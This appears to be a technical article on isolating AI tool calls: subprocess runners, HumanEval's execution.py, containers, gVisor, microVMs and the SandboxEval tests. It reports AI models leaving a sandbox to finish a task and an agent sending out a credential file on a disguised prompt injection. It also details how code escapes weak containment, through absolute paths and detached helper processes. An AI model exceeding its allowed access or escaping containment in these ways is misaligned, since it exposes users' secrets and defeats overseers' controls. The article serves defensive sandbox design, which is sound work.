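# Running AI tool calls in subprocesses and temporary directories: what this protects against and what it does not

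## What a tool call can reach when it runs in a subprocess

A language model produces text, so developers connect it to a harness to let it act on a computer. The harness is a program that passes text to the model, receives the model's requests for action and carries them out. Each request, such as running a command, writing a file or fetching a web page, is called a tool call. When a tool call contains code, the easiest way to run it is in a subprocess, a separate program that the harness starts on the same machine.

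Many harnesses take a few simple precautions when they run a subprocess. They start it in a temporary directory, a folder that exists for one run and is then deleted. They withhold some or all environment variables, the named values (often passwords and keys) that a program passes to the programs it starts. They also set a timeout, after which the harness stops the subprocess. These precautions are useful, but they don't create a sandbox, in the sense of an environment where something other than the program itself enforces limits on what the program can reach. The rest of the machine is still there, even though code that starts in an empty folder with almost no environment variables can appear isolated.

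### From the model's text to the result

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise sales.csv, a table of monthly sales. The user's home folder, on the same machine, holds a cloud credential file, a text file with keys that let any program act on the company's cloud account. The assistant doesn't need that file to write the summary.

The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, here just one, which runs Python code. The model cannot open the table itself. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes the exchange as a contract in which the model only emits a structured request, naming a tool and its arguments, and then waits. In this example, the argument is a few lines of Python that read sales.csv and print totals. The harness runs those lines and sends the printed output back to the model in its next request.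 The model then writes the summary or makes another tool call, and the loop continues until it makes no more calls.

The harness determines what the model can reach, because it sets which machine runs the code, under which user account and alongside which files. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and a hosted code runner, on its own servers, so the developer's machine is not exposed to that code. More often, the developer's own program runs the code, and a careless choice of machine, account or directory exposes the developer's files.

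### A generic runner

A minimal version in Python looks like this:

```python
import os, shutil, subprocess, tempfile

def run_tool(code, input_file):
    with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as folder:
        shutil.copy(input_file, folder)
        result = subprocess.run(
            ["python3", "-c", code],
            cwd=folder,
            env={"PATH": os.environ["PATH"]},
            capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=30)
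    return result.stdout + result.stderr
```

The first line loads four standard modules, and the `def` line names the function and its two inputs, the model's code and the file to work on. The `with` line creates an empty folder, which Python deletes along with its contents when the indented block ends, even if it ends in an error. The `shutil.copy` line puts a copy of sales.csv in the folder, so a buggy script can ruin the copy without changing the original.

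`subprocess.run` then starts a second Python interpreter, the child process, and the line below it passes the model's code to the child. `cwd=folder` makes the temporary directory the child's working directory. According to Python's *subprocess* reference page, a child inherits all of its parent's environment variables unless the programmer supplies a replacement set. Here, `env` supplies only PATH, which lists the folders to search for programs, so the child does not inherit a cloud key kept in the harness's environment.

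On the next line, `capture_output` collects what the child prints, and `text=True` decodes it into text. With `timeout=30`, Python kills the child after thirty seconds and raises an error, which a real harness would catch and report to the model. The last line returns the printed output and any error messages.

### What the child inherits

The Linux manual page for creating a process, *fork(2)*, explains that parent and child run in separate memory spaces. A crash in the model's code therefore leaves the harness running, and ordinary code in the child cannot overwrite the harness's variables. Before the child's program starts, Python also closes the child's copies of the parent's open files and connections, except for standard input, output and error.

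Even this separation is limited, because the model reads the results of every tool call. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that although two programs cannot read each other's memory, tools that an agent calls in sequence all leave their output in one model context, where the output of one can steer the use of the next. If the child prints a line of text while reading sales.csv, the model reads that line before it decides on its next tool call, and no setting in the runner changes this.

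The default is weakest on permissions. The kernel, the core of the operating system, decides whether a process may open a file or a network connection, and it does not distinguish code that a model wrote from other code. Each process carries user and group IDs, and a child inherits copies of its parent's, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. The kernel checks file access against those IDs, so if the user who started the harness may read the cloud credential file, the child may too. The runner removed the key from the environment, but the child can still read the same key in the home folder.

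The IDs also determine which other processes a process may send signals to. A signal can stop a program, so the child can stop the user's other programs, including the harness. The runner doesn't change network access, so the child can contact any server that the user's other programs can, including servers reachable only from the company's internal network.

Starting a subprocess does not lower privileges, and the harness may not have lowered its own. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that people install on their own computers. It describes them as programs that run with the full privileges of whoever launches them and have no internal boundary to contain a fault in one component. Its benchmark collects 446 published security advisories about the source code of one such agent, OpenClaw. Those advisories cover many kinds of fault besides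 missing isolation, so the number does not measure this gap, but it does suggest that the code around the model deserves as much suspicion as the code the model writes.

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that five run the model's commands in Docker containers (described below). Three others, Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode, run them in the user's own shell with no isolation. mini-swe-agent starts a fresh subprocess for each command, much as the runner above does, and Codex CLI uses restrictions built into the operating system. Of the remaining three, Cline records the state of the files so that the user can roll back, Moatless Tools keeps edits in memory, and Agentless never lets the model run arbitrary commands. Rombaut credits mini-swe-agent with "process-level isolation", which is accurate if the term means separate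 memory and a fresh shell for each command, not a limit on file access.

### The working directory is only a starting point

Setting `cwd=folder` determines where relative paths start, but it does not confine the subprocess to that folder. According to the Linux man page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel resolves absolute paths, which start with a slash, from the root of the file system, and all other paths from the working directory. The model's code therefore gets the copy in the temporary directory when it opens `sales.csv`. If it opens a file by its absolute path, the kernel ignores the working directory and checks only whether the user running the code may read that file.

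Bazel, a tool that builds large software projects, uses directory sandboxes to make builds reproducible. If a compiler reads a source file that nobody declared as an input, Bazel will not rebuild when that file changes, and a shared cache may then spread the wrong result to every developer on the project. Bazel therefore runs each build step in a directory that contains only the declared inputs. However, Bazel's *Sandboxing* says that tools can still reach other source files by absolute path, and that processes "can freely access all files on the file system".

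One of Bazel's sandbox variants, `processwrapper-sandbox`, fills a directory with links to the original source files, runs the command there, moves the declared outputs out and deletes the directory. It should work on any Unix-like system and resembles the runner above, except that the runner copies its input. Copying is a little safer because a program that writes through a link changes the original. A stricter variant, `linux-sandbox`, uses namespaces, a Linux kernel feature that gives a process its own view of the system. It makes the whole file system read-only except for the sandbox directory. The documentation gives the example of a buggy test that would otherwise delete the user's home folder. This variant can also cut off the network if the developer asks, and it reliably kills every process at the end, including background ones.

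In the sales.csv case, `linux-sandbox` would keep the model's code from deleting or altering the credential file, but the code could still read it. The code could then send the key straight to an outside server unless the optional network setting blocked it. The Linux variant does not normally work inside a Docker container, so Bazel automatically falls back to the simpler variant there. A developer who wants the build to fail rather than lose the protection has to list the permitted variants explicitly.

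A working directory can serve as a boundary if something enforces it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that lets the agent write inside the current working directory and blocks changes to files anywhere else. The directory may be the same one that `cwd` would have named, but setting `cwd` alone would not block those changes. Network traffic has to pass through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each destination.

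### Where harm comes from and what it can touch

How much this matters depends on what one expects the code to do. The most frequent problem is probably a mistake, such as when the model misreads the task and writes a clean-up step that deletes the wrong folder. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads, for example in a comment field of sales.csv. The model may also pursue something nobody asked for, such as a shortcut that uses files or accounts outside its task.

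Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups mistakes and unrequested pursuits together as model misbehaviour, counts prompt injection among external attacks, and adds misuse by the user. Separating mistakes from unrequested pursuits is more useful when judging a subprocess, because the precautions work much better against mistakes. A script that goes wrong by accident mostly uses relative paths and stays in the directory where the harness put it, but code written to pursue a goal will use whatever paths the goal requires. Anthropic expects more capable models to make fewer mistakes and be better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and reports that its own models have left a sandbox to complete a task. If that expectation is right, the temporary directory mainly guards against a problem that will shrink as models improve.

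One of Anthropic's internal tests closely resembles the sales.csv example. In February 2026 a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but contained an instruction to send out the cloud credential file from the home folder. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 attempts with that prompt. On a prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic reports that attackers succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. These results need not conflict, because in the internal test the instruction arrived as the user's own words, and Anthropic's defences inside the model rely heavily on what the user appears to want. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the file from being sent. The protections it names are a network rule that blocks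 the outgoing request and a file boundary that keeps the credential folder out of reach, and the generic runner has neither.

There are four things to protect, and the runner treats them unequally:

- **Secrets**, such as keys, passwords and private data. The runner removes them from the environment and leaves them in files.
- **Host files**, meaning everything on the machine outside the temporary directory. The runner shields the original sales.csv by working on a copy, though only from code that does not go looking for the original.
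- **Availability**, the continued working of the machine and its services. The timeout bounds how long the child runs, but the child may fill the memory or the disk well within thirty seconds.
- **Later runs**, which should start from a clean state. Python deletes the temporary directory, while a changed settings file in the home folder stays and can affect the next session.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

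Claude Code at first requested the user's approval before each tool call. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the prompts and paid less attention the more of them they saw. The alternative is to use boundaries that are enforced without the user's involvement, and three kinds are common.

A container, usually made with software such as Docker, is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network. In the example, the developer would build a container with Python and a copy of sales.csv in it. Unless the developer chose to connect the home folder, it would not appear in the container's file system, and code could not reach it by an absolute path. The weak point is that containers normally share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes. Containers also take time to run and maintain. *Sandlock*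 (2026), which proposes a lighter alternative, argues that containers and small virtual machines can be excessive for a Python call that takes 50 milliseconds. This partly explains why plain subprocesses remain popular.

gVisor puts a second kernel, written as ordinary software, between the program and the host. Programs ask a kernel for things through system calls: open this file, start this process. In a plain container those requests reach the host's kernel, perhaps after some filtering. gVisor intercepts them and handles them in its own code, which reimplements much of Linux in the programming language Go. If a program asks for its own process number, for instance, it gets an answer from gVisor's table, and the host's kernel never receives the question. The developers say that an attacker would have to exploit both kernels at once to get out, and that the two share no code. The price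 is some speed and some compatibility, since a program cannot use a kernel feature that gVisor has not rebuilt. Nor does gVisor protect anything that the developer has deliberately made available inside. If the configuration includes the home folder, the second kernel will serve up the credential file on request.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own complete kernel. It runs under a program called a hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, which hostile code would have to break through to reach the host. Full virtual machines take time to start and tie up memory, so developers often use smaller versions, called microVMs, for short jobs. Firecracker, a widely used microVM monitor, starts one in the low hundreds of milliseconds according to *Tracekit Box*, and *SideKernel* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud services and the commercial agent platform E2B among its users. Anthropic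 uses a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The machine contains a settings folder and the workspace folder that the user selects, while the user's credentials stay in the host's key store. A misbehaving model could still damage the workspace. The host's security software also cannot see inside the virtual machine, which is a drawback for companies.

These boundaries differ in strength, but the choice between them is not the only one that matters. In Anthropic's experience, the hypervisor and gVisor have been dependable, while a network filter the company wrote itself failed. For the user with the sales table, much depends on whether the credential file is inside the boundary.

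## HumanEval's test runner: a child process, a temporary directory and a time limit

Many harnesses that run model-written code follow a design that OpenAI published in 2021 with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems for testing language models. Each problem gives the opening lines of a Python function and describes what it should do. The model writes the rest, and unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, check whether the function returns the right values. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) reports that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each.

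HumanEval tests a model's code by running it. In the example in OpenAI's README, the model answers each problem 200 times, so the harness runs 32,800 programs that nobody has read. Some of them will loop forever, and a few may delete files. The harness deals with this in a file called execution.py. The copy that Noah Shinn added to the repository of Reflexion, a coding agent from 2023, is 230 lines long.

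### The steps of execution.py

For each answer, the harness creates a shared list to hold the verdict and starts a child process. As with the generic runner, a crash in the model's code ends only the child. The child also disables many of its own functions, so it needs a disposable interpreter. On Linux, the child starts as a copy of the harness, including its memory, so it holds whatever the harness had loaded, such as HumanEval's reference solutions. A fresh interpreter that receives only the program to run, like the one in the sales.csv example, avoids this.

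The child then creates a temporary directory and makes it the working directory, so a program that writes to `output.txt` writes there instead of in the folder with the evaluation results. The harness runs four programs at a time by default, and the separate directories also keep them from overwriting each other's files.

Next, the child saves three functions it will need to delete the directory and calls `reliability_guard`, which disables many Python operations. The child then joins the problem's opening lines, the model's answer and the unit tests into a single program.

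Before running the program, the child replaces the standard input and output. Anything the program prints goes into a memory buffer that nobody reads, which keeps thousands of programs from flooding the terminal. Trying to read input raises an error, so a program that asks the user for input fails at once instead of waiting. The buffer has no size limit, so a program that prints in an endless loop will fill the child's memory until its time runs out.

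The child now sets a timer, three seconds by default, and runs the program. If the timer expires, the kernel sends the child a signal, and a Python signal handler raises an exception that should end the program. The child writes "passed", "timed out" or "failed" to the shared list, restores the three functions and deletes the temporary directory.

The timeout exception doesn't always stop the code on time. Python handles signals only between its own instructions, so a long calculation inside a compiled library can delay the exception well past the limit. Generated code may also catch every error and retry, in which case it catches the timeout exception too. The parent process therefore waits one second longer than the limit, for a total of four seconds by default, and then kills the child if it is still running, using a signal that no program can catch. If the result list is still empty,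 the parent records "timed out".

That later kill also leaves the temporary directory on the disk, because the child is supposed to delete it and is killed before it can. The generic runner for sales.csv does not have this problem, because its parent process deletes the directory.

OpenAI supplies six sample answers to a trivial problem, a function that returns 1, so that users can check their installation. Three are correct. Of the others, one tries to delete a folder with a shell command, one to sleep for ten seconds and one to ask the user for a number. The deletion is a weak test of the guard because it would fail even with nothing disabled, as Python would look for a program whose name is the entire command and find none.

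### Functions set to None

`reliability_guard` disables functions by replacing them with `None`. After `os.remove = None`, for example, a program that calls `os.remove` gets an error and the file is not deleted. The guard disables 26 functions in Python's `os` module this way, along with functions for deleting whole folders and starting other programs, and it blocks the import of five modules. The accidents OpenAI lists in the accompanying comment are removing files, killing other processes and the fork bomb, a program that starts copies of itself until the machine stalls.

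This is quite effective against accidents. If a model writes a clean-up step that deletes too much, it will nearly always use the standard functions, which now fail.

The guard is not a security boundary, because the assignment only changes a name inside one interpreter. The process still runs under the user's account, and the kernel will still carry out its requests to delete files. Python code can make such a request in many ways, including through compiled libraries and modules that reach the same system call under a different name, and a list of forbidden names would have to cover all of them. The runner's own clean-up depends on this, since the child deletes its directory with functions it saved before the guard ran. To close the gap, the limit must be enforced where the program cannot change it, in the kernel or on a separate machine.

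The list also does not disable `open`, so a program can use an absolute path to read or overwrite the cloud credential file in the home folder. It does not block network access either. The child process also inherits all of the harness's environment variables.

HumanEval runs the model's program in the same interpreter as the code that writes "passed", so the score is reliable only if the program doesn't interfere with it. This hardly matters when the model is just trying to write a correct function. A harness that has to allow for cheating should run the program in one process and judge its output in another.

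OpenAI states in the guard's comment that "This function is NOT a security sandbox", and in the README it tells users to run the harness only inside a robust sandbox. It also commented out the line that executes the model's program, so users must open the file and find the warning before they enable the line. The warning says that model-generated code is highly unlikely to be overtly malicious but may be destructive "due to a lack of model capability or alignment".

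That estimate was fair in 2021 for a model that failed most of the problems and had no information about the machine it ran on, but it is a poor basis for running an agent in 2026. Anthropic now reports that its own models have left a sandbox to finish a task.

### The sandbox that OpenAI used for its own runs

Chen and colleagues describe a separate sandbox that OpenAI used around execution.py to add protections the runner lacks. The sandbox was meant to prevent generated programs from modifying a host or network, gaining persistence on it, reaching sensitive resources or exfiltrating data.

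To protect the host, OpenAI chose gVisor over plain Docker, because ordinary containers can share resources with the host. To restrict network access, it wrote firewall rules in eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the Linux kernel. The rules blocked all inbound and outbound connections except those needed to control the experiment.

Suppose one of the 32,800 programs looked for a cloud credential file and tried to send it to an outside server. On a developer's laptop, execution.py would not prevent either step. In OpenAI's setup, the program would find the file only if someone had put it in the container, and even then the firewall would block the outgoing connection.

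OpenAI released the runner's code but only described the sandbox, in three paragraphs, so other projects could easily copy the runner but had to build the sandbox themselves. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, adapted the file for its `code_eval` metric and left the line that executes the generated code active. All Hands AI's documentation for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, lists the same guard function. Both kept the comment that the function is not a sandbox. Shinn's README includes a different warning, against running Reflexion in an insecure environment.

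### Time, memory and disk

HumanEval's three-second limit applies to elapsed time. The kernel can also measure processor time, which counts only the time a processor spends running the program. The elapsed limit stops the sample that sleeps for ten seconds, but a three-second processor limit would let it finish because sleeping uses almost no processor time.

A limit on elapsed time can fail a correct program because the machine is busy. If a program needs two seconds of processor time but gets only half of one processor, it takes four seconds and HumanEval records "timed out". The same limit on processor time would have let it pass. Processor time can also exceed elapsed time. A program that keeps four processors busy for three seconds uses twelve seconds of processor time.

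Whether to limit elapsed time or processor time depends on what the program waits for. *HexaShell* (2026), a harness for agents that write code to control robots, runs programs that spend much of their time waiting for a robot to respond, so it limits processor time, which excludes the waiting. *WeightBench* (2026) sets the processor limit equal to the elapsed-time limit. A program on one processor cannot reach the processor limit before the elapsed-time limit, so the processor limit is mostly a backup, but the kernel enforces it even if the harness has crashed.

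A time limit is harder to choose for agents. Three seconds is more than enough for a function that sorts a list, but an agent may need to run an analysis overnight. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports one trial in which the agent's terminal hung for 82 minutes. In two other trials, whose commands included one with a twelve-hour limit, the agent tried to stop a program by searching for its name. The search also matched the agent's own command line, which included the task prompt and therefore the program's name, so the agent killed its own session. A harness should therefore stop programs itself, using the process IDs it recorded when it started them.

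A time limit does not cap memory or disk use. `reliability_guard` accepts a maximum memory size, but execution.py calls it without one, so memory is uncapped by default. OpenAI warns in the README that correct programs may fail when the machine runs short of memory, and advises users to free some. The runner does not limit disk use either. If the disk can write one gigabyte per second, four programs sharing it could write about three gigabytes before their timers expire, and any program the parent has to kill would leave its files behind.

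*CodeAlchemy* (2026), a project that rewrites code to produce training data, sets a fuller range of limits. Each sandbox allows 30 GB of memory, 30 processes, 1,000 open files and 30 seconds of processor time, and sends everything the code writes to a file system held in memory. The project ran 288 sandboxes at once on 12 machines, where one program using too many resources could otherwise have disrupted many others.

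The kernel applies most limits of this kind to each process separately, so thirty processes limited to 30 GB each could in theory claim 900 GB. *WeightBench* also sets a maximum file size, but that limit applies to each file, so a program can still fill the disk with many small ones. A cap on the combined memory of all the processes prevents the first problem, and a scratch folder of fixed size prevents the second.

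### Processes that outlive the time limit

When a harness kills a child process, the signal goes only to that process. Any program the child started keeps running, and the kernel assigns it a new parent. HumanEval mostly prevents this by disabling the usual functions for starting programs, which the small functions it tests don't need. A coding agent has to start compilers, test suites and web servers, so its harness can't disable those functions.

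*MemMux* (2026), which presents a tool for supervising many coding agents on one machine, measured the effect by starting agents with one child process each, shutting them down in different ways and counting the child processes still running ten seconds later. Killing only the agents left every child running. With one agent, that was one process using 30.6 MiB of memory, and with ten agents, it was ten processes using 303 MiB. Shutting down the whole process tree left none running, whether through MemMux or through tmux, an ordinary terminal session manager.

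According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), the Claude and Gemini agents leave background processes behind, while OpenAI's Codex agent (not the 2021 model of the same name) cleans them up.

A harness can deal with the child's descendants in several ways. The simplest uses a process group, a set of processes that the kernel can signal together. A new process joins its parent's group unless a program arranges otherwise. In Python, the harness can put the child in a new group and later kill the group:

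```python
child = subprocess.Popen(command, start_new_session=True)
try:
    child.wait(timeout=3)
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    os.killpg(child.pid, signal.SIGKILL)
    child.wait()
```

The option on the first line also gives the child a new session. A session is a set of process groups, originally everything that a user started from one terminal. Interactive shells put background jobs in separate groups but keep them in the same session, so a harness that kills every process in the session also kills these jobs. The watchdog in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) works on whole sessions.

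Programs can also leave a session. Background services do this for a legitimate reason, to keep running after the user logs out. *AuthorityLens* (2026) includes starting a program in a new session among its process-control tasks, alongside routine ones such as pausing a job.

Control groups, a Linux feature, close this gap. The kernel places every new process in its parent's control group, and starting a new session doesn't change that. The harness can kill every process in the group together and cap their combined memory, which also solves the 900 GB problem. This works only if the harness denies the child permission to change control-group settings.

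Stopping a container has a similar effect. A container normally has its own process list, and when the first process on it ends, the kernel kills the others. The harness has to stop the container itself, though. Killing only the Docker command that launched it may leave the container running, because a background service manages it.

For example, a harness might have a three-second limit and let the model's code start other programs. The child starts at second 0. At second 1 it starts a helper, such as a small web server for a test, that is set to run for 60 seconds. The child then gets stuck in a loop, and the harness enforces the limit at second 3. The table shows the helper's state at second 4, when the child has stopped in every row.

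| What the harness kills at second 3 | Ordinary helper | Helper in its own process group | Helper in its own session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the child | running | running | running |
| The child's process group | stopped | running | running |
| Every process in the child's session | stopped | stopped | running |
| The child's control group | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| The container | stopped | stopped | stopped |

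A surviving helper still has 57 seconds to run at that point, and can write files and use the network while the harness reports that the tool call has ended. A three-second limit on processor time would help only sometimes. Each process has its own count, so a helper that calculates without pause from second 1 would reach its limit at about second 4, but a web server waiting for requests might never reach it.

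HumanEval's own timer would do no better than the first row if its guard permitted helpers. At second 3 the exception ends the model's program inside the child, the child exits normally, and the parent has no child left to kill. Because helpers can outlive a child that exits normally, a harness should kill the group or container after every tool call, including those that finish in time. It should do this before deleting the temporary directory, because a helper that is still writing can make the deletion fail halfway.

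All of these remedies assume that the harness is still running at second 3. *CodeAlchemy* handles the case where it isn't by ending the sandbox whenever its parent process ends. Looking for stray processes afterwards is less reliable. *MemMux* checks once per second for processes that have left their task, but according to its documentation, it can miss a process that detaches before the first check.

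### The same design in 2026

Published systems still use HumanEval's arrangement, with different additions. *ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several model-driven roles plan, write and review a function, and only a test run decides whether to accept it. The tests run in a fresh Python subprocess with a five-second limit on elapsed time. The subprocess inherits no environment variables, and the runner removes some built-in functions and blocks modules for networking and for starting programs. This is stricter than HumanEval on several points, but the bans are still implemented inside the interpreter. That is probably adequate for two small models writing textbook algorithms on a local machine, but the paper calls it a "sandbox", which implies stronger protection than it provides.

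Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026), in *Self-Evolve With a Reference*, train models that solve mathematics problems with the help of Python. Each block of code runs in a new subprocess that keeps nothing from earlier calls, with a limit of 30 seconds, 1 GB of memory and 1,024 characters of code. A training run makes many such calls, and a subprocess takes few resources to start. The listed settings do not restrict access to files or the network.

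*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hands parts of a task to newly created agents and uses two levels of isolation. Code for general research questions runs in a temporary directory for at most ten seconds, with a ban on risky shell operations such as deleting files or changing permissions. For benchmarks in which the agent works in a shell or repairs real software, commands run in a Docker container or a comparable hosted environment, with limits of several minutes. This division seems sensible, although a ten-second limit does not stop a script from reading a credential file.

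*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which tests model-written scripts in the statistics language R, describes the design's limits most plainly. Each script runs in a new process and its own directory, with limits of 30 seconds of elapsed time and 30 seconds of processor time. The paper states that this separates runs and bounds their length but "is not a security boundary", since nothing restricts access to the network or the file system. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026) describes a coding agent that permits only listed commands and cuts off long output, and similarly claims bounded operation but not formal safety.

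Other projects keep the bans and add a real security boundary. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) scans each experiment for forbidden calls, much the same ones that HumanEval disables, then runs it in a Docker container with 8 GB of memory and removes the container afterwards. *HexaShell* restricts imports and file access within Python but has the kernel enforce the limits that matter. It keeps the Python restrictions because they produce clear error messages. These are useful because a model that reads "this module is not available" can try something else, whereas an error from the kernel may be hard to interpret. *MuninAI* (2026), a framework for research groups, applies its sandbox from the first import onwards, because importing a module runs code. The sandbox has no network access, a read-only file system with one scratch directory, and caps on memory, processes and elapsed time.

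A runner like HumanEval's is enough for scoring short, self-contained functions when the main worry is a bug and the machine holds nothing worth stealing. It also works well as the inner layer of a stronger sandbox, as in OpenAI's own runs, where it stops one bad program from spoiling thousands of results. It is unsuitable when the code has to start other programs, the model reads text from strangers, or the account running the harness can open a credential file.

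## SandboxEval: 51 tests on a laptop and in a restricted cluster

OpenAI told HumanEval's users to supply their own sandbox, but they can't confirm that a sandbox works just by reading its configuration. A network rule may never take effect, or someone may have given the container access to a folder of credentials and forgotten about it. Running test programs inside the sandbox and recording what they can reach is more reliable. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) describes 51 programs for this purpose. The researchers work at the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes.

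The tests are meant for people who evaluate language models. They run the test programs in place of the model's answers, so the programs have the same account, files and limits that the model's code would have. The suite requires only a Linux system.

### How the researchers chose the tests

Machine learning researchers, software engineers and infrastructure specialists chose the tests together, drawing on published work about vulnerabilities in AI-generated code and on industry experience. Nineteen tests check what information code can find: ten cover the system (such as its hardware, users and environment variables), six cover folders, and three cover file ownership and permissions. Seventeen check whether code can read, change or run files, or alter their permissions. Eight check whether it can communicate with the outside, such as by web request, email or upload to cloud storage. The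 last seven cover dangerous operations such as filling the disk, gaining administrator rights and shutting the machine down.

Some of these tests succeed even in a well-configured container. For example, most programs can read the time zone, and many need to. The researchers included such tests so that a team could go through the list and decide what its code needs to access.

The researchers also tried generating the tests with three 7-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama, Meta's 2023 coding model. On average, only 16% of the answers were valid Python, or 40% after the researchers removed explanatory text from around the code. Most of the valid ones still couldn't run without changes, often because imports were missing, so the researchers wrote all 51 tests by hand. Current models would do much better, but someone would still have to check that each test measures what its name suggests.

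### Dyff, the platform under test

The researchers ran the suite on Dyff, their institute's open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Users upload their own analysis scripts, so Dyff has to treat all of them as potentially malicious.

Dyff runs on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a cluster of machines. Each untrusted script gets its own pod, the unit in which Kubernetes starts one or more containers. The script runs without administrator rights, under the strictest of the three policies in Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards*. gVisor handles the script's system calls. A network policy blocks all traffic except outgoing connections to a few cluster addresses that Kubernetes needs. Dyff checks that the user may see the requested data and then supplies a read-only copy. Kubernetes limits the script's running time and use of resources.

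This is far more than the sales.csv runner or HumanEval's runner provides, but it is no longer unusual. In Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation*, Kubernetes developers now document gVisor as a way to isolate AI agents' untrusted code.

### Results in Dyff

| Tests | Reached | Blocked | Likely reason for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (19) | Hardware details, environment variables, folder listings, file permissions | Sensors, other users and their processes | The container's separate view of the system |
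| Files (17) | Reading system folders, writing in /proc and /tmp | The administrator's home folder, changes to system files | The ordinary user account |
| Communication (8) | Nothing | All eight | The network policy |
| Dangerous operations (7) | Nothing | All seven | Resource limits, the network policy and the ordinary user account |

gVisor accounts for little of the last two rows. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, it relies on the host's control groups to prevent resource exhaustion, and network rules have to come from outside it. A developer who copied only gVisor from Dyff's configuration would therefore still have a sandbox with open network access.

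The most useful finding was that the test code could read every environment variable, including fields that held keys, IP addresses and SHA-256 hashes (short fingerprints of files). Rabin and colleagues reviewed whether the container needed these variables, but they don't report whether any of the keys gave access to anything. Some of the variables may have been harmless, since Kubernetes puts the addresses of its own services in each container's environment by default, and the official Python container image sets variables that hold a public key's fingerprint and a file hash. A team should know which variables its code can see and pass on only those the code needs.

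The researchers also searched folders up to ten levels deep and counted 527 readable files, 5,901 writable files and 7,122 executable ones. Every writable file was in /tmp, which programs use for scratch files, or /proc, where the kernel presents information about running processes as files. Each process has its own set of files in /proc, so the writable count depends partly on how many processes are running.

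The three counts also look inconsistent. They include fewer readable files than executable ones, although a program that a user can run is normally readable as well. The search may have listed each file under only one heading, but the researchers don't explain the discrepancy. The totals are also a poor measure of risk, because one readable credential file on a laptop is worse than thousands of writable scratch files in a container.

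### The same tests on a laptop

Rabin and colleagues noticed that researchers often run model-written code directly on their own computers. On a research laptop, all of the communication tests succeeded, as did the tests that restart or shut down the machine. Running the tests in a temporary directory would not have changed these results.

The laptop run also makes the Dyff results more convincing. SandboxEval records "denied" whenever a test fails to produce the expected result, whether or not the sandbox stopped it. If the test that sends a text message failed because a library was missing, it would be recorded the same way as a blocked connection. The success on the laptop shows that the communication tests work when nothing blocks them, but a library could still have been missing from Dyff's container. SandboxEval doesn't report laptop results for the other dangerous operations.

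### Inferring harm without causing it

The researchers took precautions in case Dyff was so badly misconfigured that a real attempt to corrupt the file system could succeed. They ran the information tests directly, since these only read data. For most of the file tests, they checked permissions and inferred that code could change a file if the user was allowed to write to it. For communication and dangerous operations, they used milder substitutes, such as writing a few random bytes to see whether code could fill a disk.

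This caution is sensible, but the inference can be wrong in both directions. The kernel may reject a write to a file in /proc even though the file's permissions allow it. Conversely, SandboxEval lists disk exhaustion as denied even though the code could write to /tmp, which by the paper's own reasoning suggests that it could use up disk space. The resource limits may well have prevented this, but only an attempt to exceed them would confirm it. The description of the method is also not entirely clear, because the results mention attempts to change file ownership and shut down the system, which suggests that the researchers carried out at least some of these actions.

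*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested seven OpenAI and Google models with built-in tools that run code on the provider's machines, using 1,260 requests for heavy use of the processor, memory or disk. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 70.2% of the tasks, while 65.1% of the tasks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview timed out. Google's thirty-second limit probably explains part of the difference.

A completed task doesn't mean that the sandbox failed, however. Chua kept the requests within the usual limits of such code runners, for example 1 to 2 GB of memory, and an outside user can't see whether the provider's machines slowed down for anyone else. The results also depend on whether the model agrees to write the code, a complication that SandboxEval avoids by using fixed programs. The best option for a developer with a private runner is to combine the two methods and use a disposable machine to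 run fixed programs that exceed the limits.

### When "accessed" does not mean that the host is exposed

A test inside a container may correctly report that it wrote to /proc or listed the root folder without having affected the host. The root folder belongs to the container. gVisor also builds its own partial version of /proc in memory, according to its package documentation on pkg.go.dev, so code that changes a kernel setting there changes gVisor's copy. Similarly, /tmp often exists only in the sandbox's memory and counts towards the sandbox's memory limit, according to gVisor's *Resource Model*.

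Finding out whether a value in a sandbox comes from the host requires checking the host too. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared 28 details, such as the processor model and total memory, inside and outside the sandboxes of five products in their default configurations. Of the three products that use microVMs, E2B and microsandbox revealed none of the host's values, and arrakis revealed one. Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, revealed ten, and gVisor revealed two.

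gVisor's two were the host's total memory and the name of the machine model. This qualifies the SandboxEval researchers' view that the system information their tests found was generally confined to the container, because on a similar setup the "memory" test might have returned a value from the host. Neither detail is worth much to an attacker alone. Daytona's ten were more revealing, since they included the serial numbers of the host's disks, which would let code recognise the same machine on a later run.

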